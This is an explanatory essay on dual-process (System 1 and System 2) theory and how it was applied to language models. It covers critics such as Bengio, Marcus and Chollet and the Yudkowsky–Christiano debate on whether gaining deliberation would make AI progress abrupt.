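# System 2 deliberation as the ability that language models were said to lack

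## What are System 1 and System 2, and how do they map onto a language model?

System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' labels for two kinds of human thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when someone recognises a face or completes a common phrase. System 2 is slow, effortful and step-by-step, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24. Psychologists call this account dual-process theory, which Güss and Powell (2026) count among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology.

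From about 2018, the labels spread to artificial intelligence, where researchers such as Yoshua Bengio used them to describe what neural networks did well and what they lacked. On this account, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, had intuition but not deliberation. It was fluent, but it could not stop and work something out. Deliberation here means doing extra computation on one problem before giving an answer, in steps that each use the result of the step before.

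### The bat and the ball

The idea that people think in two ways is very old, but the modern theory grew out of experiments on logic in the 1970s. The psychologist Peter Wason had devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, D, 3 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than 3 can break the rule. Evans and Stanovich report in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) that around 10 percent of people get this right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the items the rule mentions. Wason and his colleague Jonathan Evans noticed that people who had apparently just matched the cards to the rule still defended their choice with logic. They proposed that one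 process had made the choice and a second, slower one had supplied the reasons.

Several psychologists reached similar divisions over the next two decades. In 1996, Steven Sloman distinguished an associative system, which works by similarity, from a rule-based one, which works on symbols. His main evidence, as Roitman recounts in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a handbook for software engineers, was that people can hold two contradictory answers at once, one that they know follows from a rule and another that still feels right intuitively. By the end of the decade there were a dozen or so theories, each with its own terms. Keith Stanovich lined them up in a table in 1999 and called the two columns System 1 and System 2 to avoid favouring any one theory's terms. (Many writers credit a paper he published with Richard West a year later.) Daniel Kahneman popularised the labels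 in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

In an early example in Kahneman's book, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of "10 cents". Kahneman and Shane Frederick thought this was because $1.10 "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents", as quoted in Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018). But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* is 5 cents.

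In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) combined this problem with two similar ones to make the cognitive reflection test. He gave it to 3,428 people, most of them American university students. A third of them got no answers right, and 17 percent got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-scoring site, fewer than half had a perfect score.

Frederick had evidence that the errors came from intuition and not just from the difficulty of the problem. The great majority of wrong answers were 10 cents. People who ended up with 5 cents had often written 10 cents first and crossed it out, and he never saw the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of other people would solve the problem, while those who answered correctly guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had been tempted by the wrong answer themselves. And people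 did much better on a version with less tempting numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is identical, but people have to calculate because no answer comes to mind right away.

Later research found, however, that some people start with the right answer and others reflect and still fail, so the test measures skill with numbers as well as the habit of checking. The problem is still the clearest illustration of dual-process theory, in which a quick default answer comes first and a slower process may or may not correct it.

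### Are there really two systems?

The two systems came to be distinguished by a long list of features. System 1 was supposed to be fast, effortless, unconscious, automatic and associative, and System 2 the opposite. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that these features do not reliably occur together. A process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. A practised driver sets off on purpose and can stop at will, which sounds like System 2, but changes gear with hardly any effort or attention, which sounds like System 1. If the features can so easily occur separately, the division into two systems may not reflect how thought is organized.

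In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), a reply to their critics, David Melnikoff and John Bargh consider whether a mental process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argue that nobody has shown that these four features correlate so as to form two clusters, and that there are good reasons to think they don't. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays their analysis of the bat-and-ball problem, the standard example of System 1. The first answer people think of, 10 cents, is uncontrollable, as System 1 processes are supposed to be, because no experimenter has found a way to make people think of 8 or 13 cents instead. But it is also intentional, a feature assigned to System 2, because it only comes to someone who is trying to solve the problem.

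Evans and Stanovich had already conceded much of this. Both had stopped using the terms System 1 and System 2, which suggest two distinct places in the brain, and had returned to Type 1 and Type 2 processes. They also agreed that most of the listed features were only typical correlates. In their view, a Type 1 process is defined by its autonomy, meaning that it runs when something triggers it, without calling on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. A Type 2 process does need working memory, and it lets people reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from what they believe. Speed and the other listed features tend to follow from this difference but do not have to. They therefore thought that critics who required every feature to line up every time were attacking a theory that nobody holds.

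Experiments give better evidence for the two systems than a list of their features does. In one series, people judged whether arguments were logically valid. One argument was that no addictive things are cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, and therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. It is invalid, but its conclusion is true, and 71 percent of people accepted it. Only 10 percent accepted an invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Other experimenters hurried people or gave them something to remember during the task. People then relied more on what they already believed and less on logic, which is what should happen if a default stays in place when the process that corrects it lacks resources. If the task had only become harder, one would expect more guessing instead.

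Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining feature that need not correlate with anything else makes no predictions. They also pointed out that Evans and Stanovich still describe Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, objects instead that the model they end up defending looks much like the single-process theory they reject. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic* argues that researchers should test, process by process, which features go together.

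The critics seem right about the long list, and hardly anyone still defends it as a definition. But the experiments with time pressure and memory load do not depend on the list. They support the narrower claim that some problems have a tempting quick answer, and that getting past it takes time and a place to keep intermediate results. That claim can apply to a machine regardless of how many systems the human mind has.

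Evans and Stanovich warn that Type 2 thinking is not the same as correct thinking, a point that people who borrow the labels tend to miss. Intuition does well where a person has had plenty of practice with reliable cues, and careful reasoning can go wrong, for instance when someone looks only for arguments that favour what they already think.

### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

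*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Each factor takes one forward pass (one run through the network from input to output), so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes.

Every pass does about the same amount of work, which matters for the comparison with psychology. In the usual design, the transformer, the text goes through a stack of layers in order, and engineers fix the number of layers before training. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore performs around 200 billion operations to produce the next token, whether that token is "the" in a routine sentence or the first digit of the answer to a hard multiplication. The number of operations rises gradually as the text gets longer,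 because there is more of it to take into account, but it does not rise with the difficulty of the question.

When a model has to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps, it must do all the work in the forward pass that produces the answer. If a problem needs more dependent steps than the model's layers can carry out, the model cannot work it through. At best, it can produce something that resembles the answers to similar problems in its training data.

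People compared a language model's forward pass to System 1 because it runs whenever there is input, draws on associations from an enormous amount of practice, and has nothing that corresponds to trying harder. Kahneman's examples of System 1 include completing a common phrase, which is close to what a next-token predictor does.

However, the comparison conflates two weaknesses, which Frederick's examples help to separate. He contrasts the bat-and-ball problem with finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. No number comes to mind for the square root, and the only way to get 138.43 is to carry out a procedure. A fixed amount of computation per token is a handicap on problems like this, which take many steps. The bat-and-ball problem needs only a line or two of algebra, which would not obviously be too much for a large network, but the model may get it wrong because a wrong answer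 is the more familiar continuation. More steps would supply the computation missing for the square root, and would give the model a chance to override the familiar wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

The analogy is also loose because it depends on whether one considers a single pass or the whole answer. Roitman reverses the usual mapping and calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines". This is reasonable for the whole answer, which comes out slowly and in sequence, with each token depending on those before it. Critics who put the models under System 1 were looking at the single pass, or at short answers that left no room for working. The same program can fit either description, depending on how much it writes before giving its final answer. The text it has already produced can serve as a kind of working memory, since every later pass can read it. The title of the essay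 on bat-and-ball intuitions, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, suggests that people may be similar, with the slow system being the fast one plus working memory.

In the account that Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman share, deliberation starts only when something interrupts the default response, and people are less likely to rethink an answer that feels right. Plain next-token prediction has no separate component that decides whether a question needs more work. Whether the model writes out any steps depends on its training and the prompt. Psychologists can ask people about awareness and effort, but it is unclear what would count as measuring either in a network. Roitman treats the System 1 and System 2 labels as an analogy about patterns of computation, which is about as much as they can support, and does not claim that neural networks share the mechanisms of human thought.

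### Scores and usefulness

If a language model acquires deliberation, the easiest way to gauge how much difference it makes is to test the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark score is the result on that set, often the percentage correct. Deployed usefulness is what a system contributes to users' real tasks, and it is much harder to measure.

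Scores on the cognitive reflection test can help predict some decisions but be almost no help with others. Frederick found that 60 percent of high scorers would wait a month for $3,800 instead of taking $3,400 now, compared with 35 percent of low scorers. But the two groups answered almost identically when asked to choose between a short massage soon and a longer one later. The test also became famous, and later studies estimated that around half of research participants had seen it before. Those people tended to score higher, but not necessarily because they had become more reflective.

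Software's usefulness also depends on what surrounds the task, so it doesn't always rise in step with benchmark scores. Benchmark problems usually come complete, and somebody already knows the answers. If a bookkeeper's program goes from getting half of her totals right to getting nine in ten right, that is a huge improvement on a test. But if she can't tell which totals are wrong, she still has to check them all, and she may save little time. A later and much smaller gain, from 99 percent to 99.9, might be what lets her stop checking.

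For simple decisions such as whether an email is spam, Roitman estimates that a language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much as a small specialised model, and that it typically takes between half a second and five seconds, while the small model can take a few hundredths of a second. Deliberation adds to this cost and delay, so it could make a system less useful for such tasks even if it made no mistakes.

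Did language models abruptly become more useful in real work once they could deliberate, or did deliberation mainly raise benchmark scores while usefulness kept growing at about the same pace as before?

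## Who said neural networks lacked deliberation, and what did they say was missing?

The best-known version of the claim came from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of deep learning (DL), the training of neural networks with many layers. He made it in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), a December 2019 keynote lecture at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. One of his slides put the two kinds of thinking side by side, with "Current DL" under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2.

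He asked his audience whether larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would be enough, and he clearly doubted it. Networks still needed far more examples than people do, relied on labels that people supplied, and made stupid errors. They also generalised poorly out of distribution, meaning that they coped badly with situations unlike those in their training data. People often manage such situations by recombining things they already know. For example, someone trapped in a car might think of breaking the window with a headrest without ever having seen it done.

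In the lecture's abstract, Bengio gave reasoning, planning, capturing causality and systematic generalisation (recombining familiar concepts in new ways) as examples of System 2 tasks. His System 2 therefore included much more than extra steps of computation before an answer. Two months later, in *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing*, Bengio (2020) showed the same slide and suggested that System 2 might have evolved to cope with change.

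Goyal and Bengio's *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020, later revised) described the structure they thought networks needed. An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learning system favor some explanations of its data over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, are usually built on the assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Goyal and Bengio called more data and computing power "important but insufficient" and wanted to add assumptions drawn from conscious human thought.

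Some of these assumptions were about causes. A formula in which a country's output grows by 5 percent a year may fit the past well but fail when something in the economy changes, whereas *E* = *mc*² continues to hold. They wanted networks to store this durable kind of knowledge in separate pieces, so that a change in one part of the world would require relearning only one piece.

Goyal and Bengio also thought that the order of the work mattered. According to global workspace theory, which they borrowed from neuroscience, specialised parts of the brain work in parallel but share information through a narrow channel that holds only a few items at a time. Working out a plan takes many passes through this channel, so conscious thought is slow and sequential. For example, a driver can chat on a familiar route but wants quiet when roadworks block the way. Goyal and Bengio saw the narrow channel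 as an advantage because it pushes the brain to keep knowledge in small pieces that it can recombine.

There was little evidence that this would work in machines. Bengio presented results in which a network of loosely connected modules generalised better than a standard design and improved a program that played Atari games. But Goyal and Bengio acknowledged that combining all their assumptions efficiently in one system was still an open problem.

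### Six frogs on a log

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had been criticising neural networks since the 1990s and wanted a more drastic change. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten weaknesses, including that networks confused correlation with causation and could not draw open-ended inferences from what they read. He traced many of these to one fundamental problem, which he illustrated with a 1997 experiment.

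He had trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks then copied even numbers they had never seen, but when he gave them 15 they returned 14. The last digit had always been 0 in training, and nothing the networks had learned about the other digits carried over to it. Adding layers did not help.

The training data fitted "copy the number" and "copy the number but end it in 0" equally well, so the networks' answer was arguably not wrong. A person prefers the first rule because it is simpler and treats every digit alike. That preference is an inductive bias, so Marcus and Bengio were partly describing the same gap.

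Marcus and Bengio disagreed about how to fill the gap. Marcus proposed hybrids that would combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, as used in ordinary programming, where a rule such as *y* = *x* + 2 applies to every value of *x*, including values the program has never processed. Bengio also wanted networks that could handle variables, but he wanted them to learn how. After the two men debated in Montreal in December 2019, Bengio bet that neural networks could achieve "symbolic-like computation" by very different means from those of classical AI. Marcus (2020) quotes the bet in *The Next Decade in AI* and concedes that a network might turn out to manipulate symbols without its designers having intended it. Observers would have to examine the network's internal workings to find out, because its answers alone could not settle the question.

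By then Marcus was criticising GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had announced in 2019. He gave it the beginnings of short texts to continue. In one, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen. In another, someone has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". It gave the right kind of answer each time, a number and then a place, but failed to follow the situation described. Google's chatbot Meena, trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2, named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite.

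Marcus thought these systems lacked what he called cognitive models, meaning internal records of who and what is in a situation that change as the situation changes. He wrote that expecting such models to emerge from ever more text was "like waiting for a miracle". He did not think reasoning was necessarily the bottleneck. CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge begun in 1984, could already draw subtle conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after engineers had translated the story into formal logic. On that view, a machine could have an excellent System 2 and still be of little use, because it would never receive information in a form it could reason about.

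### Buying skill with practice

François Chollet, a researcher at Google, thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Roughly, of two systems equally skilled at a task, the more intelligent is the one that needed less built-in knowledge and practice to get there. In a remark quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he said that intelligence is the process and skill is only its output. With enough training data, an engineer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so a high score may be little evidence of how the system would handle a new one.

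François Chollet proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. Like Bengio, he criticised how networks generalised, but he did not say that they needed to think for longer. Comparing only scores can also hide differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

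### Did networks even have System 1?

Some people had praised deep learning in terms close to the System 1 comparison. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Marcus replied that people understand sentences in under a second, which machines could not reliably do.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) drew a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and symbolic reasoning. But human System 1 has a basic grasp of causes and some common sense, and in their view machine learning had neither. Like Marcus, they favoured hybrids.

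Most of their paper consists of questions for other researchers. Human System 2 handles one hard problem at a time. They asked whether this was a "bug or a feature", and whether machines should copy it, since a computer could follow several lines of reasoning at once. They also thought a machine would need some form of introspection to recognise when a problem was too hard or too important for a quick answer.

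Daniel Kahneman had made the comparison himself by January 2017, when Fortune (2017) reported his comments on AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go. He said that AI seemed to be imitating the intuition of System 1, which was remarkable because the logic of System 2 was "much easier to program". This can be reconciled with Bengio's view. Programmers had written software for logic and arithmetic for decades while failing at face recognition, but nobody knew how to get a learned, intuitive system to do that kind of reasoning on problems in ordinary language. By December 2020 Kahneman was a regular guest at AI events, and the programme of *AI Debate 2* (2020) lists him on a panel about neuroscience and psychology moderated by Marcus.

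In her 2019 essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin found that GPT-2's writing flowed very naturally as long as she only skimmed it. One sample, about the discovery of a herd of unicorns, read like a real science press release, but a reader who concentrates notices that the animals are named for their distinctive horn and yet have four horns. She argued partly that people on autopilot miss such errors, and that people do much of their reading and writing that way. If so, fluent text is weak evidence that its author, human or machine, was thinking.

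### A language model with a checker

Nye, Tessler and colleagues mention the same four-horned unicorns in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021). They go further than the other critics by building a System 2 and measuring what it adds.

They first gave the bat-and-ball problem to GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. It answered 10 cents, as most people do. When they raised the total price to $1.20, $1.30 and $1.70, it answered 20, 30 and 70 cents. The right answer for $1.70 is 35 cents. A model that had only memorised the famous wrong answer would have kept giving 10 cents, so GPT-3 seems to have subtracted a dollar from the total without checking the result, as people do.

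They left the language model unchanged and added a checker. The neural network proposes the next sentence of a story, and GPT-3 translates it into a simple logical form. A small program that tracks the state of the story, which they call a minimal world model, then tests whether the sentence is possible. If it isn't, the network proposes another. For example, suppose Daniel has picked up an apple and the network proposes "Mary dropped the apple there". GPT-3 translates this as drop(Mary, apple), and the program rejects the sentence because it has recorded Daniel as the holder.

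They tried this on three sets of tasks. bAbI consists of simple stories about people, places and objects, with questions such as where the apple is. CLUTRR has stories about families, and the checker rejects contradictions, such as someone being both a person's parent and that person's uncle. In gSCAN, a program receives an instruction such as "walk to the big square" and must produce the right moves on a grid. The checker simulates the moves and accepts them only if they end at the target location that the network predicted separately.

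| Task and measure | Network alone | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI: questions answered correctly | 29.0% | 100% |
| CLUTRR: stories with no detected contradiction, openings from the dataset | 60% | 96.1% |
| CLUTRR: the same, openings mostly written by the model | 36.4% | 93.5% |
| gSCAN: ordinary test items | 57.2% | 74.7% |
| gSCAN: familiar adverbs with new verbs | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| gSCAN: targets in a direction absent from training | 0.0% | 0.01% |

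The perfect score on bAbI came from 200 questions. GPT-3 only translated each sentence into logical form, while the world model kept track of the story. GPT-3 could evidently process individual sentences well enough to translate them, but it could not keep track of the whole story when it had to answer by itself.

The CLUTRR percentages are less impressive than they look, because the same checker removed the contradictions and counted them. Nye and colleagues therefore asked people to choose between continuations. They recruited 101 participants and kept 80, who preferred the checked version 84 percent of the time when the openings came from the dataset and 79 percent when the model wrote them. The comparisons covered only cases where the checker had rejected the network's first attempt. When the researchers replaced the symbolic checker with a neural network trained to recognise contradictions,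 the preference fell to 51 and 58 percent, close to chance.

The gSCAN results show most clearly that the method is limited because a checker can only choose among the network's proposals. After training on just 5,000 examples, the network often included a correct sequence of moves among its up to 50 candidates for an ordinary item. When the target lay in a new direction, it almost never did.

Someone also had to write the rules by hand, which is feasible for family relationships but not for most subjects. The bAbI result does not show why GPT-3 failed when used alone. It may have lacked a model of the story, or been unable to work through all the changes in the story with the computation available for an immediate answer. Later in 2021, Nye and other colleagues tried having a model write out its intermediate steps.

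### Four claims under one label

These authors were making at least four different claims, and each implies a different test.

If a network takes too few serial steps, it should succeed on the same problem once it has room to take more. If it cannot manipulate symbols, extra steps may not help much, because each one can fail the way Marcus's network failed to copy 15. A network with poor causal or out-of-distribution generalisation may reason well in familiar conditions but fail when they change. A network without a world model will contradict itself about who has the apple, even when each sentence makes sense by itself.

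The claims overlap in practice. For example, a written list of who holds what would be both a crude world model and a set of intermediate steps. But progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others. In the table, "central" marks a claim that an author's case depends on.

| Author | Too few serial steps | No symbol manipulation | Weak causal or out-of-distribution generalisation | No world model | Expected remedy |
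|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio; Goyal and Bengio | Yes | In part: variables, but learned | Central | Yes | New architectures and training, within deep learning |
| Marcus | No | Central | Central | Central | New hybrid architecture |
| Chollet | No | No | Central, without the stress on causes | No | A new test to redirect research; more data would only buy skill |
| Kahneman, in Fortune | No | Loosely: "logic" | No | No | None given; thought System 2 easier to program |
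| Booch and colleagues | Raised as a question | Central | Yes | No | New hybrid architecture |
| Constantin | No | No | No | Loosely: text that contradicts itself | Not her subject |
| Nye and colleagues | No | Central | Tested, with mixed results | Central | Symbolic checker added without retraining |

Nobody in the table expected scale alone to be enough. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known case for scale at the time, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods using more computation eventually outperform other methods. Marcus answered that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed domains, unlike common sense.

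The column for serial steps is nearly empty because few critics said that networks lacked them. Even Bengio and Goyal, who came closest, treated sequence as one part of a larger structure that they wanted to build into networks. Yet many people now use "System 2" to mean working step by step, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does when it contrasts this with answering directly, which it calls System 1. *Learning to Play* (2026) keeps the older sense, pairing System 1 with learning and System 2 with planning and symbols. By the newer definition, a language model that writes out its reasoning has acquired System 2, but Marcus could accept that and still say that what he had asked for was missing.

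## Why would one missing ability make progress abrupt?

People who thought that neural networks already had intuition and lacked only deliberation had a reason to expect sudden improvement. They could argue that a system missing one necessary ability stays weak however much its other parts improve, then becomes far more useful once it gains that ability.

### The last gear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, applied this reasoning to intelligence as a whole. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on the argument, quotes his remark that removing "a few simple gears that are 2% of a machine's mass" can cut its performance by much more than 2%. His example was feral children, who have human brains but grew up without the ways of thinking that culture passes on.

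A steam locomotive with a missing valve moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps 1 kilometre an hour. With the valve fitted, it might reach 100. A locomotive with 95 percent of its parts does not run at 95 kilometres an hour. The valve may be cheap and simple, and it makes such a difference only because all the other parts are already in place.

A missing gear can therefore be a minor change of design. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, from the same wiki, uses its title for the separate idea that the final step to human-like AI will be a big breakthrough. Bengio and Marcus both expected System 2 to require substantial new architecture, but the missing-piece argument would hold equally well if deliberation turned out to be easy to add.

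Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have but have had far less than 10 percent of the impact on the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his debate with fellow AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, adds that neuron counts roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to what the animals could do, while the second came with language, mathematics and eventually spaceships. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had already used human evolution as evidence of how much ability increases when more resources go into intelligence. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he concluded that a fairly small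 change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to improve performance in many fields at once.

Yudkowsky himself pointed out a flaw in the comparison with gears. Evolution can't build a brain around a missing part and add that part last, as an engineer can with a machine, because every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had. The leap still needs an explanation, and he thought an obvious candidate was reflection, the brain modelling or controlling itself. That is close to what the critics of neural networks meant by System 2.

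It is also easier to show that a machine needs a part than to show that a new part would improve it. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) considers whether people differ in intelligence because some carry more harmful mutations than others. If so, the distance between an average person and Einstein mostly reflects damage, and it "may tell us very little" about how hard it would be to make a human-level intelligence smarter. (The essay doubts that mutations explain everything.)

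### Five abilities multiplied

Suppose a bookkeeper's program has to understand a request, find the right invoices, work out what is owed, enter the result and notice if something looks wrong. Each step needs a different ability, and the job fails if any step fails. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole job succeeds is the product of the five separate chances:

*U* = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃ × *a*₄ × *a*₅

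If a program's usefulness is the product of five abilities, with four at 0.9 and the ability to work things out at 0.1, its usefulness is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066. It completes roughly one job in fifteen. Perfecting the four strong abilities would raise usefulness only to 0.1, but raising just the weak one to 0.9 would increase it ninefold, to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The jump disappears if a second ability is also at 0.1. Usefulness then starts at about 0.007, and fixing one of the two weak abilities only raises it to 0.066. That is a ninefold improvement, but the program still fails more than nine times in ten, so the bookkeeper has little reason to use it. When somebody later fixes the other weak ability, usefulness rises to 0.59, and people may give that ability all the credit.

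The jump also disappears if the missing ability develops gradually. If it improves by 0.1 a year for eight years, usefulness rises by about 0.066 every year and reaches the same 0.59.

| Case | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|
| One weak ability, fixed at once | 0.066 | 0.59 |
| Two weak abilities, one of them fixed | 0.007 | 0.066 |
| One weak ability, fixed over eight years | 0.066 | 0.59, in equal yearly steps |
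| Abilities that substitute for one another, the weak one fixed at once | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Gradual improvement can still end in a jump if an ability only counts above some threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year after 1903, but their speed didn't affect the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. If the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to cross in 1903, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The jump was so large because planes had been getting faster for sixteen years before they could fly far enough to cross. Similarly, if a language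 model's other abilities improve while it lacks deliberation, the jump should be larger the later it gains deliberation.

The last row of the table shows the case where abilities can make up for one another. Usefulness is then the average of the five abilities instead of their product, and it rises from 0.74 to 0.90, which is worthwhile but not transformative.

When a program lacks an ability, a person usually supplies it. The bookkeeper can work out what is owed herself and leave the rest to the program, so a program that can do both saves her some time on a job that was already getting done. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a similar point about cars. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work people can.) Self-driving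 cars will not make navigation on the roads abruptly better, because human drivers already use computers to navigate. But people cannot fill every gap, since a computer cannot give its reaction speed to a driver who is doing the steering.

Performance on real jobs falls somewhere between the product and the average of the ability scores, and the numbers here are only illustrative. But the argument depends heavily on deliberation being the last missing ability. If Marcus was right that networks lacked world models as well as reasoning, adding deliberation would only raise the product from 0.007 to 0.066.

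### Worse versions first

Christiano replied in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. In 2021 Yudkowsky commented on it passage by passage, and the two then debated it in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They were discussing AI powerful enough to transform the world economy, but much of their reasoning applies to any single ability, including deliberation.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. People will start using it and developers will work on its weaknesses. He therefore forecast that world output, which currently takes about 25 years to double, would double over some four-year period before it ever doubled within a single year. He gave the faster scenario, in which the one-year doubling comes first, a chance of about one in three.

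He expected the weak one of the five abilities to pass through 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on its way to 0.9, with people using the system at each stage. The history of steam power fits this gradual path better than the story of the missing valve does. Early engines were so inefficient that they were mostly good for pumping water out of mines, and engines could pull trains only after many decades of improvements.

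Christiano admitted that the chimpanzee comparison was awkward for him. He answered that evolution had not been selecting for science or technology, so it could go a very long time without making simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because nobody had cared about profit before. AI companies do care about usefulness, so they should find such improvements early. AI Impacts makes the same objection to the chimpanzee comparison and adds that humans may owe their success more to sharing innovations through language than to greater individual intelligence.

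Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming smooth progress instead of demonstrating it. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs does not necessarily have 95 percent of the ability. He asked where to find the earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower. He thought one could always find a precursor by looking closely enough, but that it might have almost none of the effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. He agreed that developers who train AI systems to be general should get a somewhat different curve from the one evolution produced.

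Christiano's argument seems strongest for abilities that many people are trying to improve. He wrote that features nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. Deliberation around 2020 was a mixed case. Bengio and others badly wanted models to have System 2 abilities, but few of them were looking for these in extra serial steps, so an easy way to provide such steps could have gone unnoticed.

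Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what should count as smooth. Researchers often track language models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and it had fallen fairly steadily as models improved. But nobody could tell from a model's perplexity what it would be able to do, and a valuable ability might appear suddenly even while perplexity fell steadily. Christiano replied that he was also willing to predict gradual change in things people care about, such as the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it.

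Yudkowsky did not expect those measures to jump early on either, but for a different reason. He argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when design is no longer the cause of delay. Approval and other bureaucracy would then be the second ability stuck at 0.1. So the two men's forecasts for the economy were similar for years ahead, and they took another three months to find something to bet on, which was a test result rather than an economic measure. They bet on whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought only a little more likely than Christiano did.

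### Measuring a jump in years

People can disagree about whether an improvement was abrupt, so a measure helps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived in one step. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts records jumps of more than ten years and calls those of 100 years or more large.

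The group looked at 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and found jumps equal to more than ten years of progress in 20 of them. Ten events caused large jumps that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. But the group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than to an average.

The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the old trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the data better.

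The same problem affects the five abilities. If usefulness had been rising by 0.01 a year, the increase from 0.066 to 0.59 would equal about 52 years of progress, while the increase from 0.007 to 0.066 would equal only about six, which is below the threshold. If usefulness had been growing by 25 percent a year, each increase would equal just under ten years of progress, because each is about ninefold.

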